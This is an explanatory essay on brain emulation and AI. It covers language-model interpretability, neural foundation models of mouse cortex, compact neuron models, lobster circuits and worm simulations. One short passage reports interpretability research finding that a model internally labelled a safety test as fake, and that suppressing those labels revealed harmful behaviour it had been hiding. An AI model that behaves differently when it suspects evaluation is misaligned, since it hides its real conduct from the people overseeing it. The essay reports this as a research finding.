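Researchers still disagree about whether such systems amount to general intelligence. Cobb says they "do not understand anything", and Ramaswamy says they have "no way to reason" as a human brain does. Byrnes wrote in a 2023 comment on his own post that he didn't expect language models to develop into AI that could do groundbreaking science. Hanson's standard, which is whether a machine can take over the useful work of a brain, avoids part of this dispute because a machine could meet it without understanding anything in Cobb's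 sense. But the machine would have to take over almost all of that work, so many separate successes aren't enough.

Hanson expected that a system might need to be complex to do all these tasks, even if a simple one could do each. The finished networks support his view. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, about 450 times as much information as the human genome. Nobody knows how to replace those weights with a short, readable account of everything they do.

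Yet the code that defines and trains a network of this kind fits in several hundred lines, excluding the parts that make it run fast on thousands of processors. Hanson was right about how much a general machine would contain, but wrong to use this as a measure of how much people would have to work out.

Most of the complexity, though, came from the data rather than the several hundred lines, and people produced the data. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that networks trained on captioned pictures partly copy the human visual system, because the captions come from people who looked at the pictures. Language models are not emulations, but they similarly get much of their content from human brains, through what people write. A de novo AI that had to learn without any data produced by people would be a stricter test of Sutton's view. Some systems have learned this way by playing board games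 against themselves, where the rules determine the score.

### Understanding that comes afterwards

Engineers can also study a trained system once it works. In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness, and a thought becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that many processes can read. The researchers looked for a similar workspace in language models.

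A language model turns a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. The researchers wanted to know which of these internal states the model was ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how a small change in the first list would alter the second. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects specific to one context. The researchers multiplied an internal state by $J_\ell$ and applied the model's usual final step, which gave a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

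In one example, the researchers asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Its visible answer was just the count, but in the middle layers they found words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. When they suppressed states of this kind, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is some evidence against Ramaswamy's claim, though he was comparing machines with the human brain, and the resemblance is partial. Global workspace theory ties the brain's workspace to signals that loop back between regions, and a transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers.

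Training produced this structure without an engineer designing it, and the researchers found it in a model that people were already using. Neuroscience played a part only later, by helping the researchers decide what to look for. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits the workspace model developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux with inspiring much of the work. This guidance was useful, but it is also a reason for caution, since people who look for a particular structure are more likely to see it. The method also mainly picks out concepts named by a single token, its results for roughly the first third of the layers are too noisy to read, and the language model remains mostly unexplained.

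Understanding an AI system after it has been built can still be useful. The same researchers found that the model sometimes internally labelled a safety test as fake, and that suppressing these labels could bring out harmful behaviour that had been hidden. Yudkowsky had worried that people who built AI without understanding it couldn't predict what it would do. That worry still applies, because training lets people build such systems first and investigate them later.

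### Distilling a mouse

In the comments on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, a member of a workshop group called "Lo-Fi Uploading" proposes that training could also replace the neuroscience that emulation seems to need. The group agreed with Byrnes that working up from the cells looks enormously complex and costly, and suggested training a network on brain recordings instead. The commenter argues that a large enough set of informative recordings indirectly encodes the structure that produced them, so a network that learns to match the recordings will recover some of that structure.

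The plan begins with a mouse in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors, some of them attached to the mouse. Programmers would build a detailed simulation of the laboratory and the mouse's body, then train a network to control the simulated body until it behaved as the real mouse had. They would train a second network to predict the first network's weights from brain scans. Together, the two networks could produce a working model of an animal from whatever data was available about it. "No neuroscience required, strictly speaking," the commenter writes, but adds that some would help in choosing an architecture that is affordable to train.

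The second network makes the plan expensive. It has to learn how scans correspond to weights, so it needs examples of mice that have been both filmed and scanned. Schons hopes a mouse wiring map will cost $100 million, and at that price even thirty examples would cost $3 billion. A coarser scan would be cheaper, but someone would have to find out whether it records enough information.

### A working model of the mouse's visual cortex

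Neuroscientists have already distilled one part of the mouse brain with some success. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to videos (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*). They held each mouse's head still in front of a screen, let the mouse run on a treadmill, and used a microscope to record neurons that glowed when active.

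The network has four modules. The first uses eye tracking to compute what the screen looked like from the mouse's point of view. The second turns running speed and pupil size into an estimate of how alert the animal was. Both feed into the third, a large network called the core, which keeps a memory of earlier frames and extracts features from the video. The last module, the readout, gives each recorded neuron a position in the scene and 512 weights, which determine how strongly each feature at that position drives the neuron.

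The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three modules for each new mouse. This works if mouse brains are similar enough that what the core learns from some applies to the rest.

They measured accuracy with a corrected correlation:

$$CC_{\text{norm}} = \frac{CC}{CC_{\max}}$$

$CC$ is the correlation between a neuron's predicted and recorded activity, and $CC_{\max}$ is an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect model could achieve, since a neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the median neuron scored above 0.65. A network trained only on that mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to reach the same score. In a different mouse, whose tissue other researchers later mapped under an electron microscope,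 the medians ranged from 0.58 to 0.76.

These scores sound better than they are, because the share of variation a model accounts for is the square of the correlation. A score of 0.65 therefore corresponds to about 42 per cent of the predictable variation, and 0.76 to about 58 per cent. The result is still impressive for a brain region this complicated. On an earlier set of recordings, the new network was 25 to 46 per cent more accurate than the previous best.

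The network also predicted responses to kinds of image it was not trained on, such as flashing dots, drifting stripes and moving noise. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. For the 11 per cent that were most selective, the angle in the model was typically within 4 degrees of the angle in the living mouse.

The team did not have to tell the network how the neurons were connected or what types they were. They did use the knowledge that eye movements and alertness affect the visual cortex, and that each neuron responds to a limited part of the scene. But removing either the gaze module or the alertness module reduced accuracy by less than 3 per cent. The training objective mattered more, since one suited to the statistics of spike counts did 9.6 per cent better than a standard measure of error, and more data brought the biggest gain.

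The weights contained some of that information anyway. Wang and colleagues could use a neuron's readout weights to predict which of eleven types it was with 32 per cent accuracy, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. This supports the commenter's claim that recordings carry traces of the structure behind them, though the traces are faint.

The model covers part of the visual system of an animal passively watching a screen. It contains only excitatory neurons, the kind that make other neurons more likely to fire. Its weights stay fixed after training, so, unlike a mouse, it can't learn from what it is shown.

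### Data as the new bottleneck

In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a much larger set of recordings, with over 150 billion measurements from more than 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice. During training, they hid parts of the data in 119 different ways and had the network fill in what was missing. The network could predict neural activity from video, forecast it from earlier activity, or infer a mouse's movements from its neural activity.

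Accuracy kept improving with more data but soon stopped improving with larger networks. In language and vision, by contrast, data has been so plentiful that larger networks have driven much of the progress. So 150 billion measurements are too few even for one region of a mouse's brain.

The total is about 65,000 measurements per neuron. At the microscope's rate of 6 to 14 a second, that covers between one and three hours of each neuron's life. A mouse lives for about two years, and the effects of learning can take days to appear. Willeke and colleagues suggest that models might suddenly gain new abilities with larger datasets, as language models have, but for now this is a hope.

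Training therefore helps AI built from scratch more than it helps brain emulation. People have been writing down their thoughts for thousands of years, and an AI company can download much of that writing, but no comparable record exists of what their neurons do. Recording a human brain the way the mice were recorded would require opening the skull and making the neurons glow, so a distilled human brain would have to rely on much poorer data or on methods that don't exist yet.

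### The same outputs from different causes

More data of the same kind might not be enough. Suppose researchers record a signal $x$ from the eye and two neurons, $y$ and $z$. In one brain the eye drives both neurons, while in another it drives $y$, which then drives $z$:

$$\text{first brain: } y = x,\; z = x \qquad\qquad \text{second brain: } y = x,\; z = y$$

All three signals are always equal in both brains, so no amount of recording will tell the brains apart. If $y$ is silenced, $z$ continues in the first brain and stops in the second. The recordings give a network trained only on them no basis for predicting which will happen.

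The mouse model clearly has this problem. Its recorded neurons are only outputs and send nothing to one another, so switching one off leaves the others unchanged, whereas in a mouse it would affect every neuron downstream. The later model of 2.3 million neurons can use the activity of some neurons to predict others, but it has learned which ones tend to be active together, and that information can't distinguish $y = x,\; z = x$ from $y = x,\; z = y$. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude more generally that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's settings, and they call for experiments in which researchers switch chosen neurons on or off and observe the effects. Data from these experiments would be better for training but slower to collect.

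Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined the inside of the mouse model as a physiologist would, by showing it drifting patterns and recording its artificial units. Some units in the early layers responded strongly to everything, which no cells in the retina do. The part of the core that handles memory was most like the mouse's visual cortex. The readout made its accurate predictions by adding up many highly specialised features, which is unlike anything in the cortex. The researchers call the model a "partial digital twin".

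The comparison with the retina is a little unfair, since the network wasn't trained on retinal recordings and nothing in its training required it to work like a retina. Bertram and colleagues also tested only one model, with a limited set of patterns. They still establish that a network can predict neurons' responses well while processing the image differently from the brain in the steps leading to that prediction. They accept that a model can make good predictions without resembling the brain internally. But that resemblance is necessary if researchers want to know what will happen when they interfere with the brain.

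A model like this might fail in new situations, as a language model trained on someone's diary would. The mouse model passed one test of this by handling kinds of images it had never encountered, but all of them were shown on a screen to a mouse with its head held in place. Nobody has shown how such a model would perform for an animal that is hunting, frightened or learning its way round a maze.

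Another reader of Byrnes's post objects that one could never be sure a high-level copy was accurate. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy a particular person, but it matters less to the Lo-Fi group, whose goal is a safe machine with human-like abilities. By the 2008 definition, they would be building a simulation. If it performed a mind's functions by different means, it would be hard to distinguish from de novo AI trained partly on brain recordings. Its builders would then have to show that the recordings added something they couldn't get more cheaply from text.

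## How simple a working model of a brain cell can be

Training can copy a single cell as well as a brain region, so it can help show how simple Hanson's cell models could be. Nobody can yet test a cell model by running billions of copies together as a brain, but neuroscientists have cell models of very different sizes, recordings of living cells to check them against and, since about 2020, neural networks that imitate the most detailed models.

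### From one equation to thousands

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron keeps track of one number, the voltage $V$ across the cell's membrane, counted from its resting level. Each incoming spike raises or lowers $V$, and the effect then fades:

$$V(t) = \sum_i w_i \sum_{t_i \le t} e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau}$$

Here $w_i$ is the strength of synapse $i$, the $t_i$ are the times when spikes arrived there, and $\tau$ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and $V$ resets to a fixed value.

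Take $\tau = 20$ milliseconds and $w = 5$ millivolts, which are values that Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used for a test cell, and suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts. A spike arrives every 5 milliseconds. Between spikes, $V$ shrinks to $e^{-5/20} = 0.78$ of its value, so after each of the first five spikes it stands at

$$5.0, \quad 8.9, \quad 11.9, \quad 14.3, \quad 16.1 \ \text{millivolts}$$

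The neuron fires on the fifth spike, 20 milliseconds after the first. If the spikes had come 20 milliseconds apart, $V$ would never have passed 7.9 millivolts and the neuron would not have fired.

Apart from one strength per synapse, the modeller has to set only three numbers: the leak, the threshold and the reset value. Because it is so simple, the model does not explain why a neuron fires or show how neurons become less responsive after repeated firing. It also leaves out the cell's shape, so two inputs have the same joint effect whether they arrive side by side or at opposite ends of the cell.

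Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the spike itself in 1952, from experiments on a squid's giant nerve fibre. In their model, charged particles cross the membrane through channels that open and close with the voltage:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}\,m^3 h\,(V-E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - g_L\,(V-E_L)$$

$C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge and $I$ is the incoming current. The other terms are the currents carried by sodium, by potassium and by a general leak. Each $g$ is the largest possible conductance, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current stops. The quantities $m$, $h$ and $n$ run from 0 to 1 and give the state of the channels' gates. Each follows a rule of the form

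$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n(V)\,(1-n) - \beta_n(V)\,n$$

where $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close. A small rise in voltage opens sodium gates, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. Then the $h$ gates shut, potassium flows out and the voltage falls. The model has four changing quantities and about twenty constants. It still treats the neuron as a single point, and most neurons have more kinds of channel than the squid's fibre.

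Multi-compartment models add the shape. The modeller cuts the dendrites into short pieces and gives each piece its own equation of the Hodgkin-Huxley kind, plus the current that flows in from neighbouring pieces:

$$C_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -I_{\text{channels},i} - I_{\text{synapses},i} + \sum_j g_{ij}\,(V_j - V_i)$$

In 2011 Etay Hay and colleagues published a model of this kind for a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, using layer 5 of a rat's cortex. It has twelve kinds of ion channel in its dendrites, and a computer has to solve thousands of equations to run it. But it leaves out gene activity and nearly all the chemistry inside the cell, and it can't learn, because its settings are fixed. It belongs at level 5 on the 2008 roadmap's scale.

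### A network that copies a pyramidal neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues asked how large an ordinary neural network must be to do what Hay's model does. They sent random spikes at changing rates to an excitatory and an inhibitory synapse on every small piece of dendrite, and recorded the simulated cell's response. The network received the same spikes and had to predict the cell's voltage and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

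The researchers first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit, given the previous 80 milliseconds of input, copied the neuron almost perfectly. They could also read the neuron's leak rate from the network's weights.

The pyramidal neuron was much harder to model. Networks that connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next didn't fit it well at any size tested. A network with seven layers of 128 units that used convolution across time did, accounting for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. For spikes, it scored 0.991 on AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. Guessing would score 0.5.

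That is very good, though slightly less good than it sounds, because spikes are rare. If a cell fires once a second, an AUC of 0.991 means about nine of the thousand or so silent milliseconds get a higher score than the one with the spike.

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor. When a spike reaches an excitatory synapse, it releases glutamate, which acts on two main types of receptor. AMPA receptors open at once and close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors stay active for tens of milliseconds and pass much more current if the membrane around them is already excited. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model but left its branches and ion channels unchanged, they needed only one hidden layer of 128 units, instead of seven layers, to reach an AUC of 0.991 again.

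The paper published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), most of the successful networks had about 1,000 units, and Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough. London warned that this doesn't make a real neuron 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one, and the number of layers depends on how close a fit is required. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later modelling paper, notes that accuracy had almost stopped improving at four layers.

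The number of layers doesn't measure how much people must understand. A short formula describes how an NMDA receptor's current depends on voltage, and modellers have used it since the 1990s. Adding that formula to the cell model increased the number of layers the network needed from one to seven. The network is large because this type of network is bad at representing the cell's rules, which people already had in a compact form.

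The target was itself a model. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that nobody can record everything that goes into and comes out of a real neuron, so there is probably more going on than the detailed model captures. A perfect copy of Hay's model would have all the same omissions. The experiment shows how much computation it takes to reproduce an existing model of a neuron, but not whether that model is good enough for an emulation.

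### Eight thousand parameters

Beniaguev and colleagues noted that their network's size was only an upper limit, since a better search might find a smaller one. They released their data so that others could try. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues soon found a much smaller model by choosing a form closer to that of a cell, which they described in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023).

Their model, the ELM neuron, has a set of memory units, each of which decays at its own rate. In simplified form, each unit follows

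$$m_t = \kappa\, m_{t-1} + (1-\kappa)\,\lambda\,\Delta m_t, \qquad \kappa = e^{-\Delta t/\tau_m}$$

where $\tau_m$ is the unit's own timescale, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor and $\Delta m_t$ is a proposed update. A small neural network with one hidden layer works out the update from the recent synaptic input and the present contents of the memory. The integrate-and-fire neuron is a similar device with one memory unit and an update that just adds up the inputs. A second version, Branch-ELM, first sums neighbouring synapses into branches, as a dendrite roughly does.

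All four of the networks below reach about the same accuracy on the same simulated cell, an AUC of about 0.991.

| Copy of the pyramidal neuron model | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|
| **Convolutional network, seven layers** | 9.2 million |
| **LSTM, a standard network with memory** | 266,000 |
| **ELM neuron** | 53,000 |
| **Branch-ELM neuron** | 8,000 |

The smallest copy is more than a thousand times smaller than the first. About a sixth of its 8,000 numbers are the strengths of its 1,278 inputs, which an emulation would have to get from the scan anyway.

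Spieler and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see which ones it needed to predict accurately. It needed the hidden layer and between 10 and 20 memory units, far more than the one or two in traditional simple models. This suggests that a small cell model can work, though an integrate-and-fire neuron is probably too small.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint, suggests that the simplest models leave out some of what a neuron can compute. The researchers adjusted the strengths and positions of the synapses on a detailed simulated rat neuron, using a neural network that imitates the cell. After this training, the single cell could classify images and sounds far more accurately than an integrate-and-fire neuron. The researchers tuned the synapses with backpropagation, so the result doesn't show whether living neurons use this capacity.

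### Human neurons

Hay's model is of a rat cell, and human cells seem to be harder to copy. In the data release *FCI neuron TCNs*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer networks of one fixed size on models of twelve rat and twelve human pyramidal neurons. For a cell firing once a second, the best network for each rat cell ranked between 2.4 and 3.2 silent milliseconds above the average spike. The range for human cells was 4.3 to 7.2, so even the easiest human cell was harder to copy than the hardest rat cell. An earlier preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes this mainly to the larger surface and different branching of human dendrites, and to denser NMDA receptors that respond more sharply. These are moderate differences in numbers and shapes, and they give no sign that human neurons need a new kind of model, though this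 comparison also used models of neurons rather than real cells.

Two recent papers come closer to living cells. Surgeons sometimes remove healthy human cortex to reach diseased tissue below it, and researchers can keep slices of it alive long enough to inject current into single neurons and record the voltage. *NOBLE* (Ghafourpour, Duruisseaux and colleagues, 2025) started from such recordings. An evolutionary search first fitted dozens of multi-compartment models to one neuron, using about 600,000 processor-core hours per model. The team then trained a single network to imitate all of these models, and it ran 4,200 times faster than they did.

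*Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 37 human neurons of three inhibitory classes. Its networks reproduced the voltage of the detailed models with an error of only 2 to 3 per cent, but the detailed models had errors of 13 to 24 per cent in the living neurons' voltage and 35 to 50 per cent in their spike counts. Making the networks copy the detailed models more exactly would therefore hardly help, because most of the error comes from the detailed models themselves.

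Some of that gap comes from noise in the neurons themselves. A neuron doesn't always respond the same way to the same current. In one class, a neuron fired on one trial but not on another in 20 per cent of comparisons. The roadmap's weaker standard requires only that a model's error be smaller than the cell's own noise. The researchers had just one or two recordings per cell, so they couldn't say precisely how much of the mismatch was noise.

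The input was also a steady current switched on and off, which is much simpler than anything a neuron receives in a brain. No synapses were involved, so the experiment didn't test how synapses on a neuron's branches interact, which is what had made the rat neuron so hard to copy. Nobody has yet fitted a model to a living human neuron receiving its thousands of natural inputs and checked that the model fires when the neuron does.

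### Twenty million versions of a lobster's circuit

Anyone building a cell model needs to know how precise its settings must be. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this in the circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach. In the animal, three groups of neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm.

They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron, with different mixtures of ion channels, and five or six strengths for each synapse, from nothing to strong enough to overpower the receiving cell. Then they simulated every combination:

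$$5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000 \text{ circuits}$$

Of these, 4,047,375, or 20 per cent, produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test, requiring each circuit to fall within the range they had recorded in 99 lobsters on 15 measures of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the original set.

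The successful circuits differed widely. Every combination of the three neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength from the weakest to the strongest. Two circuits could produce nearly the same rhythm even when every setting the researchers compared differed at least threefold.

This is partly good news for emulation. Lobsters evidently function without identical neurons, and if a rhythm can survive threefold differences in the parts that produce it, a builder may not have to measure each synapse and channel exactly.

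It also means that a builder can't infer the settings from activity, and a wrong setting might matter only when something else changes. Real lobster circuits change their output when modulating chemicals reach them, and Prinz and colleagues expected that fewer of their model circuits would pass if they also had to respond properly to those chemicals. An emulated person whose neurons matched every recording made at rest might still react wrongly to fear or to a night without sleep.

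This tolerance has limits. Forty-four out of 45 circuits failed the strict test, because the settings have to work in combination. Ghafourpour and colleagues found the same problem when modeling a single human neuron. They took pairs of detailed models that each matched the neuron and chose parameter values between the two, but the resulting models weren't realistic. A builder who averaged measurements from many cells could therefore end up with a model neuron unlike any of them.

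*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of the same circuit, took 100 different sets of parameters with similar outputs and disturbed each of them. Changes to the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changes to the neurons' own channels. If brains are like this circuit, errors in the cell models will do more harm than errors in the measured strengths of connections. That would make emulation harder, because a scan shows a synapse's size much more readily than a cell's mixture of channels.

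### How many cells need a model

In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues analyzed more than three million cell nuclei from about a hundred places in the adult human brain and grouped them by which genes were active. They found 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, some of which were glia rather than neurons. The boundaries depend on the sorting method, so neither figure is a firm count of cell types, but the larger is close to the few thousand types found in mice.

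The Hodgkin-Huxley form has worked for neurons from squid to humans, with different channels in different amounts, so most of the work of modeling a new type is finding its parameter values, not developing a new theory. At 600,000 core hours for each detailed model, fitting one model to every subcluster would take about two billion core hours. A supercomputer with a million cores could do that in under three months.

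One model per type won't be enough, though, because neurons of the same type differ. In the study of 37 human neurons, one network could cover all 16 cells of a fast-firing class only when it received six numbers describing the detailed model it had to imitate, such as the model's baseline voltage and how often it fired in response to a standard current. When the network received only the two numbers that had been enough for a single neuron, its errors in the spacing of spikes almost tripled. Six numbers is encouragingly few, but the researchers got them by simulating detailed models already fitted to recordings of living neurons. Someone emulating a whole brain would have to infer them from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

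It is equally unclear what a brain model must include besides neurons. Glia, chemical modulators, direct electrical junctions between cells and particular proteins may all matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues list their importance among the field's central open questions. Current models mostly omit modulators. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual animal, in the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, and then testing which details a model needs to match that animal. This would produce an evidence-based list of the necessary details, though it would apply only partly to humans.

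### Whether spikes are enough

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Dong Song* (2019), Song argues that a model of each neuron's input and output is enough to reproduce human-level intelligence, given a detailed map of the connections. Neurons influence one another through spikes, so what happens inside a cell affects the others only through the spikes it sends. Song builds implants that help a damaged hippocampus store memories. They use a model trained only on the spikes entering and leaving the tissue, and they have had some success in improving the memory of rats, monkeys and people.

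He doesn't think every spiking model is adequate, and considers both linear integrate-and-fire neurons and the model in his own implants too simple. But he sees no need to model ion channels, because many different mixtures of channels produce the same behaviour, as they did in the lobster circuits. The ELM neuron, which appeared four years after the interview, is roughly the kind of model he has in mind, with a rich response and no channels. It supports his guess that fewer equations can reproduce the detailed model's behaviour.

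Song admits that his view would be hard to prove. He guesses that most neuroscientists, if made to vote on a level of detail, would also choose spiking neurons, but that many would hesitate to call spikes sufficient. He also grants that neurons affect each other through the electric fields around them, which spikes alone don't explain. The oxytocin cells are a clear case of neurons that coordinate by means other than spikes.

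Jones and Myers, who want molecular detail, can accept much of what Song says about a neuron's response at a given moment. They object that activity also alters the molecules in a synapse and the genes in the nucleus, which changes how the cell will respond later. Song's principle still holds formally, since one can always describe a neuron as a rule that turns its entire past input into its next spike. But that rule has to cover a lifetime of input, and nobody has tried to fit one over more than a tiny part of that.

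### Milliseconds and years

All the successful copies cover short periods of time. When the ELM model is used to copy the neuron, its memory units normally fade over 1 to 150 milliseconds, and the simulations it learned from last six seconds. The first network for human neurons worked with recordings of about half a second. But the molecular processes behind taste aversion can run for eight hours, nearly 200,000 times as long as the slowest of those memory units takes to fade. According to *Local processors*, a review of what dendrites compute, experience changes neurons over seconds to weeks, and some changes last for life.

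Beniaguev and colleagues suggested that learning could be modelled by changing only the strengths of the synapses, while the network's deep layers stay fixed as a description of how this type of cell combines its inputs. The 2026 preprint in which a simulated neuron learned to recognise images gives this some support, since the network copy of the neuron remained useful while the strengths changed. If they are right, an emulation would need one compact model per type of cell and a rule for changing the strengths.

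That rule might be short, like the one that trains an artificial network, or it might differ for every type of cell and depend on modulators, sleep and which genes are active. The experiments on fast responses don't show which is true, because the researchers either held the synapses fixed or changed them by a method of their own.

Finding the rule for how a neuron changes over time will be harder than copying its fast response. Spieler and colleagues could draw on as much simulated data as they liked because a detailed model of the cell already existed. No tested model of comparable detail describes how a neuron changes over a month, so researchers would have to work from living cells, but the electrodes that record a neuron's voltage from inside rarely stay in place for more than a few hours.

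## Whether cell models and a wiring map reproduce an animal's behaviour

Researchers can try Hanson's procedure on a small animal without waiting for perfect cell models. They take the animal's connectome, give every neuron a simple rule, stimulate the simulated senses and compare the simulation's response with the living animal's. They don't need to know beforehand how the brain produces the behaviour.

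The strength of the evidence from a lifelike simulation depends on how its builders set the model's parameters. They take some from measurements of the animal, assume others, and adjust the rest until the output looks right. A simulated worm that crawls only after its builders have adjusted thousands of connections is much weaker evidence than one that crawls the first time they run it.

### Why the worm is still unsolved

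Researchers have not yet fully emulated the worm *C. elegans*, even though they have had a map of its wiring since 1986. It ought to be the easiest case, with just 302 neurons, roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells).

The map doesn't record how strong a synapse is, how a neuron responds to its inputs or, in many cases, whether a connection excites or inhibits. To measure these properties directly, a researcher has to dissect an immobilised worm and attach an electrode to one cell, or at most a few, at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and inferred the other values from similar channels in other species. Its simulated nervous system could make a simulated body crawl, but the body sent no signals back to the nervous system.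 Most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire spikes, so modellers can't simply reuse the spiking models that work for larger animals.

Filming the neurons is easier, but the worm bends as it moves, which makes the cells hard to follow. One of the larger sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the head, less than twice a second, for 16 minutes per worm. The original map was also a composite of five animals, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. (Worms behave much alike all the same, so many of these differences may not matter.)

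### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to a pulse of light and glowed when active. They held each worm still, switched on one neuron for up to half a second, watched the others for 30 seconds, and moved on to the next. Across 113 worms they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

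The researchers then simulated the same experiment on a computer. They took the connections from the wiring map, inferred from gene activity which ones excite and which inhibit, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to have a stronger real one. But over all pairs, $R^2$, a common measure of fit, was below zero, which means the model's predictions were less accurate than using the average response for every pair.

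Wrong guesses about the synapses could explain this, so the researchers fitted the strength and sign of every connection in the wiring map to the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

Some of the missing signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons also release peptides, small molecules that drift through the tissue to any cell with the right receptor. In mutant worms that can't release them normally, a smaller share of neuron pairs responded, and the wiring-based model fitted somewhat better. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. Three kinds of neuron that were not expected to respond to RID, based on the map, responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only through peptides,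 and some peptide signals act in less than a second.

The worms in this experiment were not very healthy. The added genes slowed their crawling to less than a fifth of normal speed. Peptides can't be the whole explanation, because the model also fitted the mutants badly. Randi and colleagues caution that similar signals could be slower or weaker in a mammal's brain, because diffusion may work unusually well in an animal a millimetre long.

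Their result is strong evidence against the idea that a connectome is enough to reproduce behaviour, but not against Hanson's view, since a peptide is a signal and his cell models would have to include it. Biologists have already matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors in the worm, but they still lack component understanding.

The experiment also partly answers Byrnes, who doubts that a team can repair a failed simulation without knowing what the circuit is for. Randi and colleagues compared a model with measurements, saw that it failed, and traced part of the failure to peptides without a theory of what the circuits do. But they knew from earlier work that neurons release peptides, so they knew which mutant to try. A process that nobody had discovered yet would have been much harder to find.

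### A worm that finds its food

The most complete worm simulation so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. By Zanichelli and colleagues' account, it models 136 neurons as branching cells with 14 types of ion channel. The modellers had electrode recordings to check five representative neurons, and derived settings for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimisation procedure then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together in roughly the pattern seen in living worms. The simulated nervous system drives a body with 96 muscles and receives signals from a simulated environment. The simulated worm crawls towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag.

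When the modellers removed the synapses, the gap junctions or the neurons' branches, the simulated worm could no longer move forward properly, so its nervous system contributes to the crawling. But the optimisation was not constrained by what biologists know about each neuron's transmitter. A connection that excites in the real worm may therefore inhibit in the model, and the model's activity can match the worm's even when the mechanisms differ. By the 2008 definition, such a match would make the model a simulation of the worm rather than an emulation. The model also reproduces only one behaviour, while a real worm sleeps, searches for lost food and learns to avoid smells associated with harm.

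Other researchers have modelled fewer neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a core group that helps control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. When undisturbed, the simulated network settles into a state that favours forward movement, as an earlier study of the worm's network found.

One could also train a network on recordings without modelling the mechanism behind them, as the Lo-Fi group proposed for the mouse. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with data from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, based on how quickly errors fell as they added data.

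### A fly brain with one adjustable number

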